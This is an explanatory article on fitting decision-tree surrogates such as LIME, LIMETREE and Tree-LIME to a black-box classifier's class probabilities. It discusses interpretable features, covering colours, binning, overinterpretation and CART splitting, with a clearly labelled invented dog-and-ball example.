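# Decision-tree rules that explain a black-box classifier's confidence

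## What a rule about a classifier's confidence says

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or loan applicants into good and bad risks. A decision-tree rule about a classifier's confidence is a statement that if an input has certain properties, the classifier gives a certain class a certain probability. Researchers in explainable AI, the study of how to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, get such rules by building a small decision tree that imitates the classifier and then reading the rules from the tree.

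They build an imitation because many classifiers are black boxes. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to systems whose internal logic is hidden from the user. A company may keep its program secret, or the program may have so many interacting parts that reading it explains nothing. In either case, an outsider can build the imitation by submitting inputs and recording the outputs.

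For each input, the classifiers discussed here output a probability between 0 and 1 for every class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest one becomes the predicted label. Confidence here means the probability that the black box assigns to a class for one input. Many authors use the word only for the predicted class, but one can also ask about the other classes, for instance why a network gave "retriever" only 0.30 when the photograph clearly shows a retriever.

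### The label and the probability

Explaining a classifier's label is different from explaining the probability it assigns to that label. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that reads scans for cancer. The system's label is "malignant" whether it outputs 0.51 for "malignant" and 0.49 for "benign", or 0.99 and 0.01. But a doctor would have good reason to order another test in the first case and much less in the second.

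With two classes, the label changes only when the probability crosses one half, so an explanation of the label misses anything that changes the probability without moving it across that threshold. Suppose that hiding one shadow on the scan lowered the probability of "malignant" from 0.99 to 0.51. The label would still be "malignant", even though the shadow may have affected the probability more than anything else in the picture.

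The probability of a single class also does not always determine the predicted label. Sokol and Flach (2025), whose *LIMETREE* method fits decision trees to the probabilities of several classes at once, point out that a probability of one half or less does not show whether the classifier predicts that class. Another class may be more probable, or the remainder may be split among many classes that are each no more probable. If the probability is above one half, the classifier always predicts that class.

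A classifier's confidence can also differ from how often it is right. A classifier is calibrated when the two match. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) explain in *Beyond Overconfidence* that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence should then be correct about 80 per cent of the time. They compared image networks of different generations on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that older designs tended to be overconfident and newer ones underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, labelled 86.2 per cent of the images correctly, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average. Even perfect calibration describes predictions only as a group. Das and colleagues observe that knowing 70 per cent of the predictions at confidence 0.7 are correct does not identify the 30 per cent that will fail.

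### Surrogate models and LIME

A surrogate model is a simple model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a black box to explain it. Its training data pair each input with the black box's output instead of the correct answer used in ordinary training. A global surrogate imitates the black box over its whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only for inputs close to a particular one, such as altered versions of a single photograph.

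Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the black box. Guidotti and colleagues note that researchers compute it with the same scores they use for accuracy, but treat the black box's output as the correct answer. A surrogate that reproduces the black box's mistakes therefore gets a high score, which is appropriate because the analyst wants to understand those mistakes too.

The standard example of a local surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The analyst first divides the input into interpretable features, which are parts or properties that a person can name, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. A program then makes altered copies of the input with some features removed, for example by greying out a patch, and records each copy as a mask, a list with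 a 0 for each removed feature and a 1 for each kept one. It queries the black box on every copy and stores the probability of the class in question. Finally, it fits a simple model g that predicts this probability from the mask, by minimising the sum, over all copies, of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))². Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its mask, f(z) is the black box's probability, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original. A limit on the size of g keeps it readable.

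The simple model in the original LIME is linear. Each feature gets one weight, and the features with the largest weights make up the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94 per cent of posts held back for testing. The explanation for one post highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

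A local explanation of this kind does not extend to the classifier as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that features that matter across all inputs may not matter near a given input, and vice versa. They also left the choice of simple model open and listed decision trees as one option. Sokol and Flach kept LIME's masks and queries but replaced the linear model with a decision tree, so an explanation can take the form of rules.

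### Trees, paths and rules

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests. An input starts at the root and follows the branch that matches each test's result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the tree's prediction. The route from the root to a leaf is called a path. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) give an example in *REASONX*, a tool for reasoning about decision trees. Their tree uses the room temperature and the number of degrees added by a heater to predict whether a cup of water is liquid. If the room is at −10 °C and the heater adds 20 degrees, the sum is 10, which satisfies the rule for "liquid" because it is above 0 and below 100.

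The tests in that tree use a sum of two features. In the simpler rules discussed from here on, each condition is a single test on one feature, such as "ball covered" or "age over 40". Logicians call such a condition a literal. A path with several conditions forms a conjunction, which joins them with AND and is true only when all of them hold. Guidotti and colleagues also describe other kinds of rule, such as one that applies when any m out of n conditions hold, but they find that rule-extraction methods typically use only conjunctions.

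Coverage is the share of inputs, or of masks, that satisfy a rule. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the rules of a single tree never overlap and their coverages add up to 100 per cent. Adding a condition to a rule never increases its coverage. Coverage matters when interpreting the probability a rule gives, because a striking probability may hold for only a few inputs.

The number at a leaf can mean two different things, depending on what the analyst fitted the tree to. State and colleagues work with trees that predict labels, where the number estimates how often the black box outputs the same label as the tree. In a tree fitted to probabilities, the number is normally the average of the probabilities that the black box gave to the inputs at that leaf. Suppose a leaf has a hundred inputs, and the black box calls each one "malignant" with probability 0.51. The label tree would show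 1.00 at that leaf, because the label is the same every time, and the probability tree would show 0.51. Reading the 1.00 as the black box's confidence would greatly overstate that confidence. All the rules that follow come from trees fitted to probabilities.

### An invented example

The example in this section and its numbers are invented. A photograph shows a dog with a ball. A black box assigns the photograph probabilities for many classes, and an analyst wants to explain the probability of "retriever". The analyst divides the photograph into three parts, the head (H), the coat (C) and the ball (B), and marks each part 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is covered. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible masks, few enough to query the black box on every one.

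| Mask (H, C, B) | Visible parts | Probability of "retriever" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | head, coat, ball | 0.30 |
| 110 | head, coat | 0.96 |
| 101 | head, ball | 0.20 |
| 100 | head | 0.90 |
| 011 | coat, ball | 0.10 |
| 010 | coat | 0.60 |
| 001 | ball | 0.02 |
| 000 | none | 0.04 |

The original photograph, with mask 111, gets a probability of only 0.30 for "retriever". The other classes share the remaining 0.70. Most of that may go to a class such as "tennis ball", but the table doesn't show whether it does. Covering the ball raises the probability of "retriever" by 0.66 when the head and coat are both visible, by 0.70 when only the head is, and by 0.50 when only the coat is. When both are covered, it adds only 0.02. A linear model of the LIME type has a single weight for the ball, so it cannot reproduce all four figures, whereas a tree can treat the cases separately.

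One rule from a surrogate tree for these eight values is:

**ball covered AND head visible → 0.93**

The rule means that if the ball in this photograph is covered and the head is visible, the black box gives "retriever" an average probability of about 0.93. The average is over the two masks that satisfy the rule, one with the coat visible and one with it covered. There are eight masks in all, so the rule's coverage is 25 per cent.

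The original photograph is not one of those two, since its ball is visible. The rule describes altered versions in which the confidence is high. The factual rule, which is the path the original follows through the tree, explains the original's confidence of 0.30. The 0.93 can be read as the chance that the dog is a retriever only if the classifier is calibrated on pictures with covered patches. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because Hekler and colleagues found that corrupting or otherwise shifting images generally raised a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, and a photograph with a patch over the ball is arguably a corrupted image.

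A tree fitted to labels would miss a difference in confidence that the same table shows. With the ball covered and the head visible, both pictures get a probability above one half for "retriever". With the ball covered and the coat visible, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.60. The label is "retriever" in all four cases, so the two rules are equally good when judged by labels. But the average probability is markedly higher with the head visible (0.93) than with the coat visible (0.78).

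## Making the features that the rules are written in

The rule "ball covered AND head visible → 0.93" exists only because the analyst cut the photograph into a head, a coat and a ball. Different features would have led to different altered pictures, and so to a tree with different conditions and probabilities. An interpretable representation is a scheme for turning an input into such features. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, studied these schemes separately from the surrogate models that use them. They complain that most researchers reuse a scheme from earlier work without asking whether it suits the problem.

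A scheme of this kind has d features and a procedure for removing each one. It also has a map from inputs to masks and a map back, which the *LIMETREE* paper writes as IR and IR⁻¹. The explained input x₀ has all its features by definition, so IR(x₀) is a list of d ones. The surrogate tree takes masks but the black box takes ordinary inputs, so the analyst needs IR⁻¹ to turn each mask z′ into an altered input z = IR⁻¹(z′).

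### Images and text

For a photograph, a segmentation program first divides the pixels into d patches that do not overlap, called segments or superpixels. Some programs look for edges, while others, such as SLIC, cluster the pixels by colour. To turn a mask back into a picture, the program goes through the pixels and applies one rule to each. For a pixel p in segment s:

z(p) = x₀(p) if z′ₛ = 1
z(p) = c if z′ₛ = 0

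Here c is the covering colour. With mask 110 in the invented example, the program copies the head and the coat from the original and paints over the ball, and the black box then scores "retriever" at 0.96. Painting is a substitute for true removal, because image classifiers need a value for every pixel.

A text needs no such substitute, because text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths and words can simply be deleted. The program splits the text into tokens, which may be single words, word stems or groups of words, and deletes every token that has a 0 in the mask. The analyst still has to choose the tokens. In "the room was not clean", a mask that deletes only "not" reverses the meaning. If the analyst treats "not clean" as one token, the program can only delete the two words together. Sokol and Flach regard text as the easiest of the three kinds of data, but they ran no experiments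 on it because there are so many ways to prepare a text.

### Tables

Table columns often have names people understand, such as age or sugar content, but a mask can record only two states for each. The simplest scheme writes 1 when a value matches the explained input's and 0 otherwise. This works for categories such as country of birth but works badly for numbers. In Sokol and Flach's example, the explained food contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g, so foods with 0 g and with 100 g would both count as lacking the feature.

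LIME therefore divides the range of each numeric feature into bins before it makes the mask, usually at the quartiles, the three values that split the data into four equal groups. The mask has a 1 if a value falls in the same bin as the explained input's value, and a 0 otherwise. If the bins for sugar are "below 40", "40 to 80" and "80 or more", then for the food with 70 g, a 1 means "40 to 80" and a 0 means either of the other bins.

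The 0 thus covers both very low and very high values, which can make a rule misleading. Suppose a black box gives the class "unhealthy" a probability of 0.05 below 40 g of sugar, 0.90 between 40 and 80 g, and 0.99 above that (these numbers are invented). If half of the altered foods with a 0 are below 40 g and half are above 80 g, the tree's rule is "sugar outside 40 to 80 → 0.52", although the black box gives no food a probability near 0.52. If nine in ten are below 40 g, the same rule gives 0.14, even though only the sample has changed and not the black box.

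### One-to-one and many-to-one maps

Once the analyst has fixed the segments or tokens and the covering colour, each mask for an image or text produces exactly one altered input, and that input corresponds to only that mask. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, call this one-to-one correspondence bijectiveness. It holds only within a single image or text, because another one has different segments or tokens. Strictly, it also requires that covering a segment changes it. If a segment is already black, painting it black changes nothing, so two masks produce the same picture.

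In tabular data, many different rows share one mask. With ten numerical features and four bins for each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of bins but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks. The mask of ten zeros alone stands for 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and each combination can contain many rows.

Converting a mask back to a row therefore involves chance. For every 0, the program picks one of the other bins at random. For every numeric feature, it then draws a value from the chosen bin, for example from a bell curve fitted to the data there. The same mask can thus produce different rows, which can get different probabilities from the black box, so the tree's leaf values can change from run to run. Because many rows map to the same mask, some guarantees of perfect fidelity that hold for images and text also don't apply here.

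An analyst can avoid the random step by drawing complete rows in their original form, querying the black box on them and then computing their masks. Each probability then belongs to a known row, although rows with very different values still share a mask. Sokol and Flach note that the sampling procedure must keep the rows close to the explained input, since the masks no longer ensure this.

For tables, a more thorough solution is to fit the surrogate tree without masks. The tree can then split the original numbers at cut points it chooses, giving conditions such as "sugar below 40". In the invented food example, it could separate all three levels of probability, while a tree fitted to masks could separate only two.

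### The covering colour

In images, the colour used to cover segments can matter more than the choice of segments. Sokol and Flach show this with a photograph of a dog in the snow, which a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84 per cent. They divided the photograph into 11 segments and covered all but one. The probability fell only to 78 per cent when they covered each segment with its own average colour, as LIME does by default. It fell to 56 per cent with a different random colour for each segment, and to 15 per cent with black.

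Filling a segment with its average colour removes little because it works like a coarse blur. A segment of plain snow, for example, looks almost the same afterwards. The borders between patches of different colours can also preserve the outline of the dog, which helps to explain why even random colours left the probability above one half. Using a single colour for all segments hides the borders between neighbouring covered segments.

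A surrogate tree fitted to pictures with average-colour patches would give this almost empty photograph a "dog" probability of about 0.78, and its rules would imply that the covered segments hardly matter. A tree fitted to pictures with black patches would give about 0.15 for the same mask. The patch colour could also change the prediction in the invented example. If the ball is bright green, filling it with its average colour leaves a green disc, and the black box might give "retriever" only 0.40 for mask 110 and 0.34 for mask 100. The rule "ball covered AND head visible" would then predict 0.37 instead of 0.93.

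Sokol and Flach also tested the effect on a larger scale, using ImageNet photographs and the Inception v3 network. They divided each picture into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments and covered an increasing number of segments, from none to all, with 100 random selections at each step. They repeated this for 11 ways of choosing the colour, including black, white, red, green, blue and pink. For every altered picture, they calculated the squared difference between the new and original probabilities of the class that the network had originally ranked first.

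Covering segments with their average colour changed the probability less than every other method, and the gap widened as the segments became smaller, since a small patch usually has nearly uniform colour. The other methods gave almost identical results. Using a different random colour for each segment had a slightly smaller effect than using one colour for all of them, but the difference was negligible. Sokol and Flach conclude that analysts should avoid the average colour, though they add that the result may not hold for other networks and kinds of pictures.

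The other colours performed similarly only on average. White and black did almost equally well across the experiment, yet a white covering would hide little in a photograph full of snow. A colour can also favour a class, as blue may favour classes that often appear against sky or water. Sokol and Flach therefore advise analysts to check the covering colour for each picture unless all the pictures have similar composition and colours.

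The findings cast doubt on one of the best-known demonstrations of LIME, in which Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs. When LIME covers a patch of snow with its average colour, the patch still looks like snow, so the probability may barely change even if the snow matters a great deal. This doubt is based on the covering experiments, not on a repeat of the wolf study.

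However, a large change in probability does not prove that the covering method is good. Black paint may lower the probability of "Eskimo dog" because it hides the dog, or because large black shapes disturb the network in some other way. The squared differences do not distinguish between these two effects.

### The number and shape of the segments

An image divided into d segments has 2ᵈ possible masks, so the 11 segments of the dog photograph allow 2,048 masks, and 40 segments would allow more than a trillion. Smaller segments can isolate a detail such as an eye, but they are harder to name, and they create so many masks that the analyst can query the black box on only a tiny fraction of them.

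The invented example shows how the segments limit what a rule can express. Suppose the segmentation program had joined the coat and the ball into one segment. Only the masks 111, 100, 011 and 000 would remain, because the coat and the ball would always appear or disappear together. The highest probability among them is 0.90, and the rule for it is:

**head visible AND coat-and-ball covered → 0.90**

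Uncovering the coat while the ball stays hidden raises the probability of "retriever" from 0.90 to 0.96. No mask in the new set does this, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, from the rule that the coat counts against "retriever". If the program had joined the head and the coat instead, the best rule would have been "dog visible AND ball covered → 0.96". The black box and its probabilities for each picture are the same in both cases.

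Programs that divide a picture by edges or colours do not identify objects, so the borders they draw may not match the objects that people would name. Small changes to a picture can also move the borders. In *Explainers in the Wild*, Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) compared explanations for 70 ImageNet photographs with explanations for versions distorted by, for example, noise, blur, fog or heavy file compression. They kept only the pairs for which Inception v3 gave the same two classes the highest probabilities. The explanations still differed, partly because the distortion had changed the segments. In one pair, compression alone changed the explanation drastically.

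Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez gave more weight to altered pictures that a person would find similar to the original when fitting the surrogate, and left the segments as they were. This reduced the average distance between the two explanations in a pair from 1,181 to 739 with one measure of similarity and to 756 with another. The results varied widely between pictures, with standard deviations of 700 or more. Their surrogate was linear, and a tree may be more sensitive to moving borders because each of its conditions refers to a particular segment.

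### The bin boundaries

Bins in a table serve the same purpose as segments in a picture. The analyst can set their boundaries with or without using the target, which is the value the surrogate has to predict. Quartiles depend only on how the data are spread. If the black box's probability jumps at 60 g of sugar and a bin runs from 40 to 80 g, the rule for that bin averages low and high probabilities. A decision tree splits where the target changes, so it would tend to put a boundary near 60 g.

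Sokol and Flach compared the two methods on four public data sets, about wines, breast tumours, house prices in Boston and diabetes. Bins on several features divide the data into boxes, and they measured how mixed the target was within each box. For class targets they used Gini impurity, which is zero when a box contains a single class. For numeric targets they used the average squared distance from the box's mean. They averaged these scores over all boxes, giving more weight to boxes with more data points.

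On the housing data, a tree needed 80 leaves to score better than quartile bins that produced 441 occupied boxes. In the neighbourhoods of individual data points, the tree needed 64 leaves against 337 boxes. On the diabetes data, the figures were 224 against 428 overall and 112 against 245 in the neighbourhoods. These comparisons use the quartile bins before they are converted to masks, a step that merges boxes and so can never improve the score.

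Part of the tree's advantage comes from how the test was set up. The fitting procedure uses the target to reduce this kind of score, whereas quartiles don't depend on the target. Sokol and Flach also scored the trees on the same data they had used to fit them. They used the correct answers from the data sets in place of a black box's outputs, which in their view does not affect the comparison. The experiment supports letting the tree choose the boundaries, but the gain could be smaller on new inputs.

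Using more bins does not necessarily help if the analyst then converts them to masks. A mask records only whether a value is in the same bin as the explained input, so the two edges of that bin matter most. Sokol and Flach derived this algebraically for a simple linear surrogate and concluded that using more than three bins per feature does not necessarily help. They also showed that someone could manipulate such an explanation by adding sample points to selected boxes, without changing the classifier.

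### Covered pictures and the training data

The main objection to the procedure is that a photograph with black patches is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A high probability for such a photograph may therefore be an artefact of the unusual input rather than a sign of how the classifier handles real dogs and balls. The objection applies especially to the maximising rule, which reports the highest leaf value for a class and so may select an artefact.

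Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of what they call overinterpretation, in which a network is highly confident in a class because of pixels that mean nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, they looked for the smallest sets of pixels that were enough to keep a network's confidence high. Their program started with the complete picture and removed pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss lowered the confidence least. It replaced each removed pixel with the average value over all pictures.

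They first applied the method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On average, fewer than 5 per cent of the pixels were enough for 99 per cent confidence. When they kept only the best 5 per cent of each picture's pixels, the average confidence of their three networks was 0.012 to 0.035 higher than on the complete pictures. Four people who were shown 100 photographs reduced in this way named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent for people who see the originals.

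Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remnants to test whether they contain real information about the classes. The results below are for ResNet18, one of the network designs.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| complete | complete | 95.2% |
| complete | selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| complete | random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| selected 5% of pixels | selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
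| random 5% of pixels | random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

The new networks did almost as well with the selected pixels as the old ones had with complete pictures. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the pixels carry real statistical patterns of the data set, and that poor calibration alone does not explain the high confidence. On this view, the network relies on patterns that people cannot recognise and that may be absent from pictures taken elsewhere.

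This argument has a possible gap, because the program used the first network's prediction to choose which pixels to keep in each test picture. The positions of those pixels could therefore reveal the class, and a new network could learn to use them. Another ResNet18, trained on complete pictures, classified only 25.8 per cent of the same remnants correctly, so the patterns were hard to recognise even for a network of the same design.

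The results for ImageNet were similar. Inception v3 needed on average about 9 per cent of a picture to be 90 per cent confident, and many of those pixels lay outside the object. They showed the edge of the plate and the table for a pizza, and sky for a traffic light. When trained on only a selected tenth of each picture, the same design reached an accuracy of 71.4 per cent on test pictures reduced in the same way, against about 77 per cent for the standard version on complete pictures.

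These figures come from networks of the mid-2010s and may not hold for current ones. Hekler and colleagues' later finding about corrupted pictures suggests a related problem, but neither study used a few large segments, as a typical surrogate tree does.

When the visible pixels were chosen at random, the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. The confident and correct answers therefore came from searching a vast number of combinations for pixels that kept the confidence high, and not just from covering most of the picture. A maximising rule also comes from a search, but that search covers only eight masks in the invented example and 2,048 for the dog in the snow. It therefore has far fewer chances to find a meaningless pattern, although a large segment of background can still have a strong effect. An analyst can also look at the picture the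 search selects and judge whether a person would recognise the class.

Carter and colleagues found that training can reduce the problem. They removed a random fifth of the pixels from each picture during both training and testing, and the networks then needed more pixels to reach the same confidence. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.2 per cent on ordinary pictures but rose from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent on corrupted ones. Only the owner of a classifier can train it this way, so an outsider who can only query the black box has to change the altered pictures instead.

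### More natural ways to remove a feature

An image-editing program can replace the ball with what probably lies behind it, such as grass, by continuing the surrounding colours and textures, or it can paste another object over the ball. Sokol and Flach think both methods match human intuition better than solid paint, but the methods are hard to automate because they work mostly when each segment contains one complete object. Using grass also changes the condition's meaning from "ball covered" to "ball replaced with grass", so the probability depends partly on how the black box responds to the added grass.

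Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, tried a simpler method. They blurred a segment, added noise to it or changed its contrast, as a poor camera might, instead of painting over it. They first tested the idea on artificial data with two features, and found that the more closely their sample points followed the real distribution of the data, the closer the surrogate came to one fitted to real data.

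The experiment on pictures used 25 originals, distorted versions of them, and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network than those in the earlier experiments. It compared the explanation of each original with that of its distorted version. When the segments were altered in the same way as the distorted picture, the two explanations were at least as similar as when the segments were covered, which is LIME's usual method. Weighting the altered pictures by a measure of visual similarity made the explanations more alike by itself, and the advantage of matching the distortion disappeared.

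Similar pictures should get similar explanations, but both explanations could still be wrong. Mild blurring has the same weakness as using the average colour, because the black box may still recognise a blurred ball. Altered pictures that look much like natural photographs tend to keep some of what the analyst wanted to remove. The surrogates in this study were linear, so it did not measure how much a tree's rules would change.

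### Features that people choose or group

People can also draw the segments by hand. A small user study in *LIMETREE* used a photograph divided into three segments, each enclosing one object, such as a cat, a dog or a ball. Conditions on such segments are easy to name, and three segments give only eight masks to query. Sokol and Flach suggest that one feature may also consist of several separate patches, for example all the parts of the background. Drawing segments for every photograph is impractical for large collections, and the analyst must still choose a covering colour.

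In tabular data, people can group related columns. A surrogate tree often picks one of several closely related variables more or less arbitrarily, so a reader may think that unemployment among men matters and unemployment among women does not, when either would have served the tree equally well. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by assigning every variable to exactly one group, called a concept. An expert can define the groups, or a program can form them from variables with a correlation of at least 0.9. Each node of the tree may then use only variables from a single group.

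Renard and colleagues tested this on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, which the data's documentation sorts into eight groups, such as housing, prices and the labour market. The black box was a random forest of 200 decision trees that voted on whether unemployment would fall. They compared their trees with those of TREPAN, an older method that can choose from all variables at every node. In both methods, a node can combine several tests, up to a limit the analyst sets. The table gives each surrogate's fidelity to the black box's labels, in per cent.

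| Tests allowed per node | Groups from experts | Groups from correlation | No groups (TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 ± 9 | 71 ± 6 | 74 ± 7 |
| 3 | 76 ± 4 | 75 ± 5 | 72 ± 6 |
| 5 | 73 ± 2 | 71 ± 8 | 71 ± 4 |

Renard and colleagues conclude that groups make the tree more readable without losing fidelity, though they consider their experiment too small to settle the question. An economic expert judged readability, and they did not test it with a group of readers. The first row is the most relevant to rules whose conditions each test a single feature. In that row, the expert groups had the lowest fidelity, 9 percentage points below TREPAN, although the margins of variation overlap.

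Changing all the variables in a group together could also make unnatural inputs less likely. A program that changes unemployment among men but not among women, for example, may create a month that could hardly occur. Concept Tree does not change grouped variables together. Its groups restrict which variables a node may combine, but every variable keeps its own value.

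## Fitting a tree to the classifier's probabilities

The surrogate tree is a regression tree, which means that it predicts a number, here a probability, instead of a label. *LIMETREE* gives a procedure for fitting one:

1. Take all 2ᵈ masks or a random sample of them. As in LIME, make the altered inputs z, query the black box for the probabilities f(z) and calculate the weights π(z).
2. Fit a regression tree of depth 1, which has one condition on each path, and measure its error.
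3. If the error is above a chosen limit ε, allow one more condition per path and fit the tree again. Stop when the error falls to ε or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

### Queries and weights

Every additional feature doubles the number of masks. Eight segments give 256 masks and 20 give 1,048,576. A black box that answers 100 queries a second would take under three seconds for the first set and almost three hours for the second. The program also has to copy the picture for every mask, so it usually works in batches to save memory.

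With many segments, the analyst has to use a sample of the masks. LIME samples 5,000 altered inputs by default, according to *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems. That is more than the 4,096 masks possible with 12 segments, but less than 0.5 per cent of those possible with 20. A new sample can produce a different tree. The analyst can fix the random seed so that the program always draws the same sample, but Sokol and Flach consider the resulting stability an illusion. They prefer to use every mask once where this is feasible.

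The weights depend on how the analyst measures closeness. *LIMETREE* compares the pictures' masks by cosine distance, which here depends only on how many segments are visible, so covering a large segment lowers the weight as much as covering a small one. If the analyst instead compares the pictures themselves pixel by pixel, covering a large segment usually lowers the weight more.

### Choosing the splits

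Most of these methods build the tree with CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a standard algorithm from 1984. CART starts with all the altered inputs in one group and predicts their average probability, because no other single number gives a smaller squared error. For each feature, it then divides the group into inputs with and without that feature, predicts the average of each part, and calculates how much the squared error falls. It keeps the split that reduces the error most, then splits each part the same way.

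When all inputs have equal weight, the reduction is

n₁ · n₀ / (n₁ + n₀) · (m₁ − m₀)²

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of inputs with and without the feature, and m₁ and m₀ are their average probabilities. A split is thus most useful when the averages are far apart and neither part is very small.

In the invented example of the dog and the ball, the eight probabilities of "retriever" average 0.39, and their squared differences from that average add up to 1.017. Each feature divides the masks into two groups of four, so splitting on a feature reduces this total by twice the squared difference between the two groups' average probabilities.

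| First split (invented example) | Average if visible | Average if covered | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 0.155 | 0.625 | 0.442 |
| head | 0.590 | 0.190 | 0.320 |
| coat | 0.490 | 0.290 | 0.080 |

The ball therefore comes first. Among the four masks with the ball covered, splitting on the head removes a further 0.372 and splitting on the coat only 0.096. With the ball visible, the figures are 0.036 and 0.008. Both branches split on the head, and the tree has four leaves:

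- ball covered AND head visible → 0.93
- ball covered AND head covered → 0.32
- ball visible AND head visible → 0.25
- ball visible AND head covered → 0.06

The leaf value of 0.32 is the least informative because it averages the classifier's probabilities of 0.60 with the coat visible and 0.04 with everything covered. These two masks account for 0.157 of the remaining squared error of 0.167.

Unequal weights change the averages. If each covered part halves a picture's weight, CART still chooses the same splits, but the four leaf values become 0.94, 0.41, 0.27 and 0.07. The second value rises most because the picture with only the coat visible now counts twice as much as the picture with nothing visible. The rest of the worked example uses equal weights.

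A linear model with one weight per part does almost as well here as the tree, with a remaining squared error of 0.175. But it predicts −0.145 for the picture in which only the ball is visible, and a probability can't be negative. A regression tree's predictions always lie between 0 and 1 because they are averages of probabilities.

### When to stop

Adding conditions can only lower the error on the masks used for fitting, so some rule has to limit the tree. *LIMETREE* writes the aim as finding the tree g that minimises L(f, g) + Ω(g). L is the weighted average of the squared errors:

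L(f, g) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π(z)

Ω measures the tree's complexity, either as its depth divided by d or as its number of leaves divided by 2ᵈ. Limiting the depth keeps each rule short, and limiting the leaves keeps the number of rules small.

This sum can't be used literally in the invented example, because minimizing it would always produce a tree with no splits. Such a tree has an average squared error of 0.127 and a complexity of zero, for a total of 0.127. The first split lowers the error to 0.072 but adds one third for depth, so the total rises to 0.405.

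The procedure avoids this by setting a limit on the error and taking the shallowest tree that meets it:

| Depth (invented example) | Leaves | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |

With ε = 0.05, the program stops at depth 2 and returns the four rules above. With ε = 0.01, it continues to depth 3, where the complete tree just reproduces the table of eight probabilities.

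Where the program measures the error also matters. *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2019) introduced Tree-LIME, which fits one tree to the probability of one class. Like *LIMETREE*, it looks for the shallowest tree within an error limit. CART fits the tree to all the altered pictures, but the error used to decide when to stop is |f(x₀) − g(x₀′)|, the gap between the black box and the tree on the original picture alone.

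A small gap for the original photograph does not mean that the tree is accurate for the other masks. In the invented example, the tree of depth 2 predicts 0.25 for the original instead of 0.30, a gap of only 0.05, but its prediction for the picture with only the coat visible is off by 0.28. The gap can even grow as the tree's average error over all masks falls. With no splits, the tree predicts 0.39 for the original, a gap of 0.09. Splitting on the ball cuts the average error by almost half, but changes the prediction for the original to 0.155 and widens the gap to 0.145. This matters for a maximising rule because such a rule usually describes pictures other than the original.

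Shi and colleagues compared Tree-LIME with linear LIME on a photograph of a living room, using the Inception network. The table shows each model's probabilities for the original photograph.

| Class | Black box | Tree-LIME | Linear LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| table lamp | 0.4785 | 0.4309 | 0.6264 |
| studio couch | 0.4203 | 0.4682 | 0.6814 |
| pillow | 0.0227 | 0.0191 | 0.0168 |

The tree was closer for all three classes. The linear models gave the lamp and the couch a combined probability of 1.31, which is impossible for mutually exclusive classes. In another test, on a handwritten seven that a random forest recognised with probability 1.0, the tree's gap was zero and the linear model's was 0.0529.

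These four comparisons use only two pictures, so they illustrate the method more than they test it. Tree-LIME also has an advantage because it chooses its tree's depth using the same gap that the comparisons report.

### Trees that CART misses

CART is greedy. It chooses the best split at each step without checking whether another choice would allow better splits later, so its tree may not be the best of its depth. In the invented example, the three features allow 12 trees of depth 2 if no path tests the same feature twice. The best one tests the head first, then the ball if the head is visible or the coat if the head is covered. Its total squared error is 0.132, compared with 0.167 for CART's tree.

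The better tree separates the two pictures that CART averaged to 0.32. Both trees contain the rule "head visible AND ball covered → 0.93", so their highest leaf value is the same. In general, the highest values can differ, and a different first split can lead to different rules.

Checking every tree soon becomes impractical. Twenty features allow 7,220 such trees of depth 2 and about 758 million of depth 3. Researchers have developed solvers that find the best tree without listing them all. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests fitting surrogates with these solvers, which could also enforce conditions such as a maximum depth. It does not establish how much this would improve fidelity on real classifiers.

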